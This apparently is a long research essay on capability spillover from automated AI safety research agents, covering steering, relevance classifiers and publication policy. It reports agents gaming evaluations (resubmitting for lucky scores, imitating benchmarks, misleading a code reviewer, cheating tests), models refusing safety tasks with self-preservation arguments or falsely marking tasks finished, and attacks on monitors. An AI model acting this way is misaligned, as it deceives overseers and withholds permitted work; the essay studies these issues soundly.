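This answer rescues the philosophy project, but redundancy can no longer be used to defend it. If companies neglect an ability, nobody else will produce it soon, so the side effects of improving it will last as long as the benefits. The case for the project then depends on how narrow the improvement is, which is what the transfer experiment tests.

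The defender also names an exception that is more worrying than general spillover. Some abilities would help an AI system seize power but are far from anything companies are trying to train. One is finding flaws in control schemes, the safeguards that stop an untrustworthy model from doing damage. Since nobody is trying to improve this skill, a safety project that improves it could have a large effect.

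Safety agents might well produce results that improve a dangerous capability without raising general benchmark scores. Suppose a team of agents attacks a monitoring program and returns 2,000 successful attacks. Developers can use them to fix the monitor, but a model trained on them may get better at evading other monitors. Its scores on MMLU, GSM8K and IFEval might not move, and its compute-equivalent gain on ordinary tasks could be 1.0, equivalent to zero days of capabilities progress. A triage system that relied on these figures would rank the finding as harmless. Developers need to test for evasion directly by measuring, before and after the training, how often the model gets past a monitor it has never encountered.

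Conjecture objects more broadly to arguments that some advance "will happen soon enough anyways". It wants a higher standard for arguments for advancing capabilities because companies have strong incentives to do so, while few alignment researchers have the time to find the flaws in these arguments. A developer could apply that standard by requiring evidence that a finding is redundant, such as a similar published method or a successful rediscovery test, and treating the finding as new otherwise.

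### Combinations, scale and delay

Some results matter only in combination with others. The hybrid H3 models, for instance, drew on several earlier findings, and a developer who measured each finding separately could have missed their combined effect. Testing every combination is impractical. The 1,601 methods from August form about 1.28 million pairs, and at half an hour of training per pair, testing them all would take 73 years on a single graphics processor.

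Scale creates a similar problem because agents test their methods on small models. Davidson illustrates this with mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each token. In his example, which uses invented numbers, the design gives a 1.1-fold gain in training runs of 10²⁰ operations and a 4-fold gain at 10²⁵. If efficiency grew sixfold a year, the design would equal 19 days of progress when measured at the smaller scale and 282 days at the larger. Testing at several sizes would show whether the gain is growing, but even the largest test would be far smaller than a frontier training run, and a method that looks useless in every test may still help at larger sizes.

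Delay is the hardest problem because researchers may measure a finding before its later use exists. In 2022, a careful test of the prompt "Let's think step by step" would have found large gains in arithmetic, but it probably couldn't have measured the gains developers later got by training models to reason at length.

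## Steering agents away from research that improves capabilities

Besides measuring capability-relevant findings, a developer can try to keep agents from pursuing them by choosing the agents' target score, starting directions, permitted methods, computing power and data. It could also train agents to decline such work. Anthropic's two studies varied several of these conditions to see how well the agents performed, but neither tested whether any of them reduces spillover. The evidence for each measure therefore comes from how agents behaved under rules made for other reasons.

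### The score

An agent scored only on safety has no reason to run experiments whose sole benefit is a capability such as better programming. This scoring does not rule out general techniques that improve both safety and capabilities, because the evaluator scores the trained model, not the method.

The developer could add a limit on capability gains. Where greater capability helps the safety score, agents would probably go right up to that limit, as they did with a different one. In week-long runs on two larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected any submission that refused harmless requests measurably more often than the untrained model. On the 32-billion-parameter model, 69 of the 73 rejected submissions failed this check. The winner scored 1.047 on a refusal scale from 1 to 10, above the limit of 1.024, and passed only because its confidence interval reached down to 1.024. The winner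 on the larger of the two models passed by 0.001. A limit on capability gains could likewise select winners whose gains are just small enough to pass.

### Assigned research directions

In April, Wen and colleagues compared two teams of nine agents on the weak-teacher problem. They gave each agent in one team its own deliberately vague research direction and let agents in the other team choose theirs. The directed team improved much faster and reached a higher PGR. The undirected agents soon settled on a few approaches, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions.

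More specific guidance worked less well. In development runs, Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of detailed ideas in advance. The pool leaned heavily towards self-training, and many ideas that sounded principled failed in practice. Agents that were committed to these ideas wasted computing power they would otherwise have moved elsewhere after the first bad results.

The August results were less encouraging. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. Agents given a human idea had to implement it faithfully first, but could abandon it after a fair try. The two groups performed about equally well.

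Chen and colleagues also tested whether several human ideas would keep a team's work varied. The task was to make a small model resist jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request. Some teams of five agents got no human idea, some shared one, and some got five different ones. Each arrangement had seven runs. The researchers sorted every method into one of eight families and measured variety by Shannon entropy:

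$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of recent methods that belong to family *i*. The result is 3 bits if all eight families are equally common and 0 if every method belongs to the same one. Teams with five ideas began at 1.9 bits and teams with one shared idea at 1.5, but the difference disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the runs, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, which is roughly the value when ten of the last eleven methods come from one family. The teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead, but within the margin of error.

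The two studies are hard to compare. The April result comes from one team of each kind, so luck may explain part of it. The shared survey of published methods may have led the August agents towards the same few techniques, whatever idea they began with.

Assigning an agent a research direction does little to prevent spillover unless the agent has to stick to it. Even then, the effect depends largely on which directions are available. Wen and colleagues classified their agents' ideas into families such as data filtering, distillation, loss functions and training curricula, all of which capabilities researchers also use. Moving an agent from one of these families to another only changes which general technique it returns.

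Encouraging variety may even make spillover worse, because agents pushed towards unusual ideas are more likely to find something capabilities teams don't know. The August agents mostly converged on whichever technique dominated the literature, and such findings are probably redundant. Besides the 98% on sycophancy, 95% of their methods for power seeking used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers.

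### Banned methods

A ban on certain training methods can stop an experiment before it runs. Chen and colleagues used bans to find out which part of a method reduces sycophancy, the data or the training objective. The training objective is the quantity a model is trained to improve, and is separate from the score the agent pursues. They repeated the search on one small model under three sets of restrictions, and a program rejected any proposal that violated them.

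The table shows the three results mentioned earlier and adds the condition with public data. It also shows how much of the gap each winning method closed on two of the benchmarks. One tests whether the model gives honest feedback, and the other tests whether it sides with users who describe a personal conflict.

| What the agents could use | Overall score | Feedback | Personal conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
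| Supervised fine-tuning on unaltered public data | 6.0% | 41.0% | 1.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on any data they could make | 4.5% | 37.0% | 1.1% |
| The same, plus self-distillation | 18.7% | 61.9% | 12.9% |
| Any method | 26.4% | 67.7% | 33.3% |

With only supervised fine-tuning, the agents could improve the model's feedback but made almost no progress on personal conflicts, and the geometric mean kept the overall score low. The agents that were free to make any data proposed more methods than those in any other run but still finished last. With one run per condition, though, the difference between 4.5% and 6.0% may be chance. Chen and colleagues conclude that the training objective mattered most in this case. They did not check these winning methods on the held-out benchmark or in audits.

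This is a problem for a developer who wants to limit spillover. New techniques probably spread more easily than datasets, so the developer might let agents produce only data. In this case, that restriction would have removed about four fifths of the safety gain. The loss was much smaller in the experiment on Claude Opus 4.8, where the agent was limited to data and still came close to the released model's safety score. Chen and colleagues imposed that limit to keep the work cheap and fast. The two experiments differ in model size, number of failures and scoring method, so comparing them doesn't show when a data-only rule would sacrifice little safety.

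Bans also leave agents free to use any technique that isn't named. Agents restricted to public data could still select and rank examples, and a good ranking method is useful to anyone who trains models. When Chen and colleagues allowed self-distillation, 127 of the 151 methods that passed the capability check used it. If a developer bans the most worrying technique, agents will probably move to the next most effective one, which may be just as general.

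The ban on copying a stronger model may have made the August findings more useful for capabilities research. Chen and colleagues wanted any gain to come from the method itself, but a frontier company has no stronger model to copy from, so it needs methods that work without one.

Instead of listing banned techniques, a developer could have a language model judge each proposal. The August study did this in its two novelty runs, where a method needed a surprise rating above 60 out of 100 from Claude Sonnet 5. A judge with different instructions could reject proposals that seem too useful for capabilities research. However, an agent rejected in those runs lost only one attempt and could resubmit as often as it liked. A few agents in the August study also tried to pass off banned plans as permitted ones, so a judge would have to handle proposals written to get past it.

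### Limits on computing power, data and reading

The August limit on computing power made reinforcement learning rare. This is a significant restriction, since reinforcement learning produced the large reasoning gains in DeepSeek's R1-Zero. But a tight limit also favours efficient methods, and other people need little computing power to try anything that works in half an hour on one processor.

Limiting the amount of training data would have changed much less. The median training set ranged from about 300 examples for social bias to 2,800 for hallucination, so a cap of 10,000 would not have affected the typical method. For seven of the ten failures, Chen and colleagues found almost no relation between training set size and score.

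A developer can also control what agents read. In a test on sycophancy, agents with a literature review but no internet access closed 29.4% of the gap, and agents with neither closed 20.7%. Removing the forum where agents shared results lowered the score from 23.3% to 17.1%. Chen and colleagues consider these results only suggestive, because each condition had one run and repeated runs varied by more than these differences.

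If the results hold up, cutting off the forum would slow the spread of a capability-relevant finding between agents, but would moderately set back safety. Choosing what agents read might steer them more effectively than giving them an idea, since they tend to adopt the methods they read about, but it couldn't remove what the underlying model already knows about capabilities research.

### Which kinds of alignment work carry the most risk

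The developer's choice of problem may matter more than any of these rules. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) distinguishes empirical research, conceptual research and direct work. Empirical research means designing and running experiments, for example to find which training methods raise scores on an alignment benchmark. Conceptual research means working out what to aim for and how to measure it, including by designing the benchmark. Direct work makes a particular system more aligned, for example by auditing its training data or supervising its training.

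Empirical research probably carries the most risk of spillover. Cotton-Barratt writes that the abilities needed to automate it "very heavily overlap" with those needed to automate capabilities research, and concludes that speeding up this kind of automation isn't a priority. His claim is about the agents' abilities, but their findings are likely to overlap too. Most of the methods from Anthropic's two studies came from empirical research.

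Conceptual research produces arguments and measures, which are harder to turn into a faster training run. The larger risk comes from making agents good at conceptual research. Cotton-Barratt calls this "somewhat fraught" because it could contribute to dangerous technologies, though he thinks it is probably worth doing. One of his suggestions is to build benchmarks for conceptual research, but capabilities researchers could also train models on them.

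The risk from direct work depends on the task. An audit of one company's training data is of little use to anyone else. But fixing a training environment that lets a model earn rewards by cheating may help the model learn the intended skill better, as well as make it more honest. Cotton-Barratt also imagines a model that is already fairly well aligned reflecting on each update to itself and helping to decide how it should change. If that worked, it would be a new way to train models, and developers would surely try it on skills other than alignment.

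### What steering could cost

A developer who wanted less spillover might therefore move agents from empirical to conceptual problems, but agents' mistakes are hardest to catch on conceptual problems. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis and colleagues define "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks" as those that lack clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Capabilities researchers can train a model, test it on a benchmark and try again, but alignment researchers can't safely release a dangerous model to see whether it misbehaves. They have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge what the results imply.

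If people reward agents for judgements that look right, the errors that remain will tend to be the ones people don't notice. Bowkis and colleagues report that on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time. Someone can catch that by reading the code, but a subtly wrong argument about what an honesty test shows could survive many reviews.

Keeping agents on easily scored problems avoids some of these errors, but those problems probably produce the most spillover into capabilities, and people would still have to work on the conceptual questions.

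Ruling out whole areas of research could weaken the evidence from the rest. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each suggest a new model is not scheming. If all ten depend on the same mistaken assumption, together they prove much less than they seem to. Suppose a developer rules out interpretability and new training methods because of spillover into capabilities, but keeps behavioural tests. The remaining studies would share more weaknesses, and a model that behaves well only during tests could pass them all.

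Bowkis and colleagues classify steering a body of research as a hard-to-supervise task, because it requires judging which directions are worth pursuing and whether the work as a whole is broad enough. Avoiding research that improves capabilities makes this harder, because a developer that bans a direction never learns what agents would have found there and so gets no feedback on whether the ban was a mistake.

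### Agents that decline capabilities research

A developer could also train the agents themselves to do safety research and decline capabilities research. This works only if the agents can tell the two apart. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, some models were less willing to do safety research than capabilities research.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave models simulated jobs as research assistants at Anthropic. Some tasks had a safety purpose, such as reducing a model's self-preservation or stopping it from reporting people to the authorities without good reason. Others were general AI research, such as improving a model's maths. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 refused the safety tasks much more often than the general ones. GPT-5 and the older Claude Opus 4.1 refused far fewer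 tasks of either kind.

The two models objected that self-preservation can be valid, that a model should not help to train itself, or that people should approve changes this far-reaching. The gap may be smaller for typical safety research, because Souly and colleagues chose these safety purposes to provoke unusual behaviour. Still, an agent that improves a model's maths on request but hesitates to make a model safer would do the opposite of what a developer worried about spillover wants.

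Some of the refusals were easy to overcome. A researcher at the institute persuaded Sonnet 4.5 to help with a real project by adding a file that explained why the work mattered, although the Opus model still refused. In simulations where models worked alone, they often marked a task as finished without attempting it, and sometimes started it after two or three automatic reminders. Agents might abandon a rule against capabilities research just as easily, because nearly every experiment in a safety project comes with a sincere explanation of how it helps safety.

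Models may also react to the wording of a request more than to its content. *Saying "for AI safety research" made models refuse more*, a small test from 2025, found that adding that phrase to a harmless paraphrasing task increased refusals in some of the leading models of the time.

UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reports that two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, almost never refused safety research in a set of 297 scenarios. The full paper, by Kirk, Souly and colleagues, adds that all four models tested sometimes completed only part of a task. The tests did not examine whether the models would refuse capabilities research.

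Anthropic has tried to block some capabilities research with classifiers that monitor a model's conversations. It released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards against requests to develop frontier language models. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company was concerned about speeding up other developers who might lack comparable safeguards.

At first the safeguard was invisible to users. Willison (2026) quotes the original policy, under which Claude would keep answering while Anthropic made it less effective by altering the prompt, steering its internal activity or lightly fine-tuning it. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After researchers protested, the company told Fortune (2026) that it would make the safeguard visible, and flagged requests then went to an Opus model. The invisible version would have been a particular problem for safety research,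 because if an agent reported that a training method had failed, its user couldn't have known whether the method was bad or Anthropic had weakened the agent.

The classifiers target work such as pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure and chip design. The methods that agents found in April and August involve none of these, so the same filter on a safety agent would let through nearly all of its spillover. A filter broad enough to cover post-training would have stopped most of the August study. The forum post *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* calls the border between frontier development and other AI research, including much safety research, "extremely blurry".

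The restriction was also aimed at other developers. Jeremy Howard, whom Willison quotes, objected that Anthropic still used its best model for its own frontier research. He argued that if the goal were to slow down, the company with the best model should be the one that can't use it for such research.

A stricter approach would make an agent unable to do capabilities research, whatever it is asked to do. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should treat "capability control" as a separate goal from alignment. They want hard limits that hold even when someone tries to get around them, imposed through the training data, the model's weights, or filters around the finished system. A developer might be able to remove a safety agent's knowledge of chip design this way without much harm to its work. Removing its ability to design and run training experiments would prevent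 far more spillover, but the agent could no longer do the empirical safety research it was built for.

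## Sorting findings by capability relevance before a person reads them

However a developer steers its agents, some of their findings will be useful for capabilities research, and someone has to pick these out. At half an hour each, one person would need about 800 hours, or 20 working weeks, to read the 1,601 methods from Anthropic's August study. By then, other agents would have seen the findings on their shared forum. A program would therefore have to sort the findings first, and people would read only the ones it flags.

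### The review system in the August study

The closest working precedent is the system Chen and colleagues built to stop their agents from cheating. Before training a model, an agent had to write a "mini-paper" about its method, without any results. The mini-paper explained why the method should work and cited at least five earlier works. It also expressed the training objective as an equation and listed the data source, the training settings and any outside models the method used. The system then locked the text and later posted it alongside the score.

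A monitor running Claude Opus 4.8 read the program and checked it against three rules. The training data could not come from the research agent or any frontier model, the program could not use benchmark data in any form, and no larger model could generate data for it. Another monitor compared the paper with the code. It rejected the method if the code did something materially different, or if the paper left out a detail that a reader would need to reproduce the run. Approval applied only to the exact code reviewed, so an agent that edited its program had to apply again. The evaluator scored only approved code.

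After each run, a separate program searched the agents' full logs, including their written reasoning. It split each log into chunks, and Claude Sonnet 5 rated every chunk from 1 (legitimate research) to 5 (the agent had carried out a cheat). If any chunk scored 4 or more, Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the whole log to confirm.

This process found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In ten, it made training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a banned plan. Some cases belong to more than one group. Only one of the 39, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three on its leaderboard. The monitor may have missed other cases.

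Using this system to label capability relevance would be an untested extension, and probably a harder task. It would require predicting whether other people could use a method to train a better model, rather than checking whether a program's code loads benchmark data.

Much of the system would still carry over. The mini-papers describe every method in the same format, and the approval rule prevents an agent from getting one program labelled and then running another. A developer could also use the approval step to hold a finding back before other agents see it.

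### What a relevance classifier would need

A classifier needs categories, evidence, a threshold and a route to human review. Four categories would cover most of the findings discussed so far:

| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General training gain | Better or cheaper training on many tasks | EM Posterior, which corrects unreliable labels |
| Inference saving | Less computation for each answer | The H3 hybrids, which generated text faster than transformers |
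| Elicitation | Getting more out of a model that already exists | Letting the April agents work without a fixed sequence of steps |
| Safety-only | No likely use outside safety | A set of questions that tests whether a model flatters its users |

The classifier should score each finding separately on the first three categories, because one finding can belong to several, and label it "safety-only" when all three scores are low. It also needs a separate warning for dangerous skills that no company is trying to improve, such as evading monitors, because findings about these could score low on all three.

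Before training, the classifier has only the mini-paper and the code, which are enough to judge how general a method is. It can judge this by how much an engineer would have to change to use the program for maths. For EM Posterior, that is little more than the data. After training, the classifier can also use the benchmark scores and how much computing power the method needed.

The first stage can't establish whether a method works. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), a system built on GPT-4.1 read descriptions of two research ideas and predicted which would do better on a set of benchmarks. It was right 77% of the time on the main test but only 63.6% on unpublished ideas, where guessing would give 50%. Newer models may do better, but a label given before training should still record what kind of method it is and leave the size of the gain to be assessed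 later.

The agent could supply some of the evidence itself. The mini-papers already end with declarations about data and outside models, and a developer could add one about other uses. *The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (Sharma, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar framework that biology journals piloted from 2017 to 2019. It asked authors to disclose in a free-text box whether their work had been reviewed for possible misuse, but gave them no structure for explaining how anyone had assessed the risk. The answer to a specific question, such as which other tasks the program could train a model for without changes to its code, would be easier to check.

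Findings that score above the threshold would stay off the forum while awaiting human review. The reviewer needs the classifier's reasons as well as its score, preferably with the lines of code that led to the score. The next step depends on who holds the decision rights.

### How well language models sort AI research

Several groups have used language models to sort published AI papers. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 LessWrong post, used a DeepSeek model to classify 55,794 papers from three major conferences by their titles and abstracts. The model labelled 2,328 (4.2%) as AI safety. Another label was "general capabilities", which makes this one of the closest existing attempts at the distinction a triage system needs. But each paper could have only one label, so a safety paper that also advanced capabilities would count only as safety.

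*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) did allow for overlap, though between safety and ethics. It counted keywords from the two fields in 6,442 papers and classed the 9.5% that contained both kinds as mixed.

The best evidence on reliability comes from *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), a study of whether safety research addresses racial harm. One language model screened 69,290 papers and kept the 12.1% that might be about safety or ethics. It kept borderline papers because a later stage could remove them but couldn't recover discarded ones. Another model then coded the remaining papers in detail and dropped those in which safety or ethics was only a side issue.

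Silva then had a model from a different developer repeat both stages on samples of the papers and measured agreement by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.89 on whether to keep a paper but only 0.46 on whether safety or ethics was central to it. The 0.46 overstates the disagreement, because most papers passed that stage and chance agreement was therefore high. A human reviewer also sided with the original model in 29 of 34 disputed cases.

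Still, the models agreed more about what a paper was about than about how much the subject mattered to it. Judging capability relevance also means judging how much something matters. The LessWrong post similarly reports that language models were poor at judging how relevant a paper is to existential risk, and that human judgements on this can be contradictory too.

Results also depend heavily on the definition. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *How we define AI safety tools* describes a classifier trained to imitate staff who labelled papers by hand. The Observatory's definition excludes work that improves the accuracy or efficiency of AI systems in general, even if it is indirectly relevant to safety. The Observatory acknowledges that there is "no objectively correct answer" to whether a paper is AI safety research. A developer would face the same difficulty with capability relevance,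 and would have to write its definition before it could measure how often the classifier was right.

### Lessons from screening biology papers

Screening in biology is a closer parallel in one respect, because screeners look for dangerous uses of research that has a legitimate purpose. Sharma and colleagues screened 52,713 papers from bioRxiv, a site where biologists post work before peer review. A keyword filter reduced these to 2,361. GPT-4.1 then read the titles and abstracts of the 1,000 most recent and scored each from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria, such as whether the work could make a pathogen spread more easily. It repeated the scoring until it had three runs, with the criteria in different orders. The researchers flagged the 232 papers that averaged at least 3 on any criterion across the three runs.

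The scores were not very stable between runs. Sharma and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where, as with kappa, 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Alpha ranged from 0.33 to 0.80, and only eight of the 17 criteria reached 0.67, the usual minimum for tentative conclusions. It is also unclear how many of the 232 flags were right, because people had not checked them on a large scale.

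A threshold that suits one model may not suit another. On the papers selected by keyword, GPT-4.1 gave an average score of 1.16 across all criteria, while gpt-oss-120b, an open model, gave 0.19. A developer that upgraded its classifier without resetting the threshold could flag several times as many findings, or almost none.

Keywords alone are a poor guide. *Discerning dangerous gain of function* (Godbold, Sharkey and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,099 papers that used the term "gain of function", which many people associate with making viruses more dangerous. Over 73% were about human genetics and mentioned no microbe. Software and human reviewers narrowed the rest to 145 that seemed dangerous, many of them reviews or studies of drug resistance. Apart from the drug resistance studies, only 15 experimental papers met the US government's criteria.

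The search term also missed relevant work. Godbold and colleagues knew of 62 papers in which researchers had given a microbe a new disease-related function by adding genetic material from another species. Only 12 of these used the term "gain of function" in the title or abstract.

Safety agents may well cause the same problem without trying to hide anything. An agent told to reduce flattery will describe its method as a way to reduce flattery, even if the code would work just as well on algebra. This is a good reason for the classifier to read the code as well as the paper.

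Human review doesn't remove the uncertainty either. *Most gain of function research is not dangerous* (2026), a commentary on the study, reports that three biodefence specialists with more than 15 years of experience each assessed 22 papers on viruses. They agreed that nine were dangerous and six were not, but split on the other seven. Such disagreements can have serious consequences for researchers. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the US government published guidance in July 2026 that stops federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in the country and expands independent review. A developer with a similar panel for AI findings would need a rule for split decisions, such as holding a finding back if any reviewer objects.

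### False alarms and missed findings

Even a good classifier produces mostly false alarms if relevant findings are rare. Suppose 32 of 1,600 findings (2%) are relevant, and the classifier catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It finds 29 of the relevant findings and misses three, but it also flags 78 of the other 1,568. Only 27% of its 107 flags are correct.

The developer can change this balance by moving the threshold. The accuracy figures in the table and above are invented, but they follow the usual pattern in which catching more relevant findings means more false alarms. Review times are based on half an hour per finding.

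| Threshold | Relevant findings caught | False-alarm rate | Findings flagged | Real | Missed | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 1% | 38 | 22 | 10 | 19 hours |
| Medium | 90% | 5% | 107 | 29 | 3 | 54 hours |
| Low | 97% | 20% | 345 | 31 | 1 | 172 hours |

Lowering the threshold from high to medium adds 69 reviews and finds seven more relevant results, or about ten reviews for each. Lowering it again to low adds 238 reviews and finds only two more. The low threshold could still be worthwhile if missing a single relevant result could do great damage, since even it saves more than three quarters of the reading.

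The 2% matters as much as the classifier's accuracy. For a base rate *b* (the share of all findings that are relevant), a catch rate *r* and a false-alarm rate *f*,

$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{br}{br + (1-b)f}$$

If capability-relevant findings occurred at the rate in the gain-of-function study, 15 in 20,099, about one in 75 flags from a classifier with the medium threshold would be correct. If 20% of findings were relevant, 82% of its flags would be correct, but it would flag 352 of the 1,600 findings and miss 32 relevant ones.

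Nobody knows what share of safety agents' findings are capability-relevant, and the answer depends on the definition. Several of the April study's published methods would count if the only test were whether they could work on other tasks, but far fewer would if they also had to be new and produce a large gain. A developer could estimate the share by having people label a random sample of findings before setting the threshold.

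Sampling is much less useful for checking what the classifier misses. With the medium threshold, three relevant findings are among the 1,493 that nobody reads. A reviewer who picked 100 of these at random would have only a 19% chance of seeing any of them. Planting findings whose relevance is already known, such as general training techniques rewritten as safety methods, would be more efficient. If the classifier caught 45 out of 50, its catch rate on findings of that kind would probably lie between 79% and 96%, though real findings might be harder to recognise.

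Grouping similar methods could reduce the work further. Nearly all the August methods for sycophancy used the same technique, so a reviewer could assess it once and then look only at what each version changed. The classifier would still have to examine every version, because the important part might be a small change.

### Where sorting could fail

A classifier that examines findings one at a time will miss those that matter only in combination. The August forum stored a copy of the code with every result, and agents often extended each other's programs, so a classifier could partly address this by assessing the whole program each time instead of the latest change. Chen and colleagues found that methods became more complex during a run for all ten failures, so a method that was harmless early on could become relevant as agents added to it. Assessing whole programs would not help with findings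 from separate projects unless the classifier could search every project's findings, and a collection that made this possible would be a tempting target for theft.

The classifier could also mislabel a method as safety-only if its capability gains appear only on larger models. Developers should treat labels as provisional and run the classifier again when a larger test or a related discovery changes the evidence. A language model could easily relabel 1,601 methods, but relabelling can't undo the publication of a method.

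Agents may also have a reason to mislabel their work. In August, they gained nothing by hiding capability relevance because nobody was checking for it. If a flag delayed a method or lost the agent an attempt, describing the method as harmless would help the agent get a better score. The eight attempts to mislead the reviewer suggest that some agents would do this. None of those eight methods reached the top three, but Chen and colleagues caution that their agents were "not strongly trying to evade detection".

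Keeping the flags secret from the agents would weaken this incentive, but an agent might work out that its method had been flagged when the method didn't appear on the forum. Using a different model for the classifier would also help. The August agents and the monitor that read their code both ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so the monitor might have missed the same things as the agents or accepted the same excuses.

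Accurate sorting creates its own risk. A capabilities team would want to start with a list of safety findings ranked by capability relevance, so the developer would have to restrict access to the classifier's results as carefully as access to the findings.

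## Publishing, delaying or withholding a finding, and whether it can be contained

Suppose a reviewer confirms that a new method for reducing flattery would also make training cheaper on most tasks. The developer may still have good reason to publish it, since other companies' chatbots flatter their users too. The developer could also publish only part of the finding, delay publication, share it privately, keep it within the safety team, or stop that line of research. Most of these choices work only if the finding doesn't leak.

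| Option | What it protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Publish in full | Other developers' models, and outsiders' chance to find mistakes | Anyone can use the method for capabilities research |
| Publish the safety result without the method | Public knowledge that the problem has a solution | Outsiders can't check or use the method, but they know it is worth looking for |
| Delay | Time to learn what the finding could lead to | Other models lack the fix in the meantime, and someone else may find it first |
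| Share with selected developers or evaluators | The models of those developers, and some outside checking | More people can leak it, and everyone else goes without |
| Keep it within the safety team | The company's own models, if the team may apply the method to them | Fewer people look for errors |
| Stop the line of work | Against stronger findings in the same direction | The safety benefits of those findings |

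Anthropic's April study shows that publishing only part of a finding may do little to contain it. Wen and colleagues left the agents' best method out of their published pseudocode, although they did not present this as a precaution. They also released the environment the agents used, with its datasets and baseline methods. Anyone could set agents to search for the missing method there, and the original search cost only about $18,000.

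In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually convincing text, but delayed releasing the larger versions because people might use them for fake news and fake reviews. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes how other researchers responded. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version of GPT-2 to show that a malicious group could do the same. A team at the University of Washington published the code for Grover, a model that writes fake news, and at first gave the larger versions only to researchers who asked by email. The team released them to everyone within months.

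### The policies of MIRI and Conjecture

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit then working on alignment theory, went much further in November 2018. Its *2018 Update* (2018) announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the organisation unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

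MIRI was trying to clarify basic concepts, such as what it means to aim an AI system at a goal, and could not predict whether success would also help capabilities. MIRI thought alignment insights might be like interval arithmetic, which keeps track of rounding errors by calculating with upper and lower bounds instead of single numbers, but doesn't make computers any faster. In that case, it should spread them as widely as possible. But they might be more like probability theory, which can't classify a photograph by itself but was central to the discovery of machine learning. Telling which was the case could take years, so MIRI was prepared for very long delays in publishing.

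The policy was also meant to help MIRI's researchers think. They had noticed themselves avoiding ideas that might be dangerous, and they reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group. Today's agents don't seem to need this protection, because they pursue whatever raises their score.

MIRI expected substantial drawbacks. Recruiting, raising money and getting feedback from outsiders would be harder, and MIRI would help other researchers less. It still predicted a significant net gain in speed.

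Despite that gain, MIRI reported in its *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) that it had made less concrete progress than expected and was scaling back the research it had described in 2018. Its director, Nate Soares, wrote that this research had "largely failed" (MIRI, 2020). In 2023 MIRI changed its strategy and listed government policy first among its objectives.

This doesn't prove that secrecy was a mistake, because the problems were very hard and an open project might have failed to solve them too. In Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, called the policy useful, if only because others would learn from its consequences. They have learned something about its drawbacks but very little about its benefits, since outsiders can't see what MIRI kept from spreading. One forum commenter pointed out that an organisation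 that publishes nothing may have nothing worth publishing.

Conjecture, the company that later argued that the "step by step" prompt should have stayed obscure for longer, published its internal infohazard policy in 2022. An infohazard is information that does harm by spreading. Under the policy's three levels, secret information was for named individuals, private information was for particular groups, and public information was for everyone. Outsiders can't easily judge whether the policy worked, for the same reason as with MIRI. Its levels would be easy to apply to agents' findings, though, because a program can enforce them on files.

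### Shared rules, near-total secrecy and a go-between

Organisations with separate publication policies can undo each other's caution. In a forum post, one alignment researcher complained that groups might have such policies but did not share or coordinate them. The researcher asked for common guidance on which results to publish, whom to consult, and what to do with unpublished results. The researcher expected alignment groups to publish most results as long as no single group could build safe advanced AI alone, and thought the case for secrecy would become stronger once a group could do so.

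A commenter suggested a rule based on a simple model in which alignment and capabilities are two quantities racing towards unknown thresholds. Researchers should publish a result if

$$\frac{\text{alignment gain from the result}}{\text{capability gain from the result}} > \frac{\text{alignment gain from all future research}}{\text{capability gain from all future research}}$$

If future research will add one unit of alignment for every ten of capability, a result that adds one for every five improves the odds, even though it speeds up both. The post's author objected that a group whose results are usually far above average should hold back one that is only just above it, presumably because publishing it would leave less time for the better ones. Nobody has units for alignment, so the rule is more useful for comparing findings than for calculating an answer.

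Another commenter recommended talking to a few senior colleagues before publishing. If researchers decide alone, the least cautious person in the field decides for everyone, and consulting only within their organisation shifts that decision to the least cautious organisation. Shared rules could prevent this, but only among people who accept them. One participant wanted the wider AI research community to help write the rules, and the author replied that the results should be kept from that very community.

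A later post on another forum called for near-total secrecy. Its author argued that far more people and money go into capabilities than into alignment, so almost any published insight helps capabilities more than alignment. He or she therefore wanted researchers to share ideas only in private with trusted colleagues, but admitted that no system for this existed and advised people to keep their ideas to themselves.

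Several commenters replied that good ideas for capabilities are rarer than safety researchers imagine. They said the field has too many ideas and researchers ignore most of them until someone has evidence that they work, so the valuable knowledge is which ideas are correct. One of them made an exception for an inexpensive training improvement that someone has already confirmed in small or medium-sized experiments.

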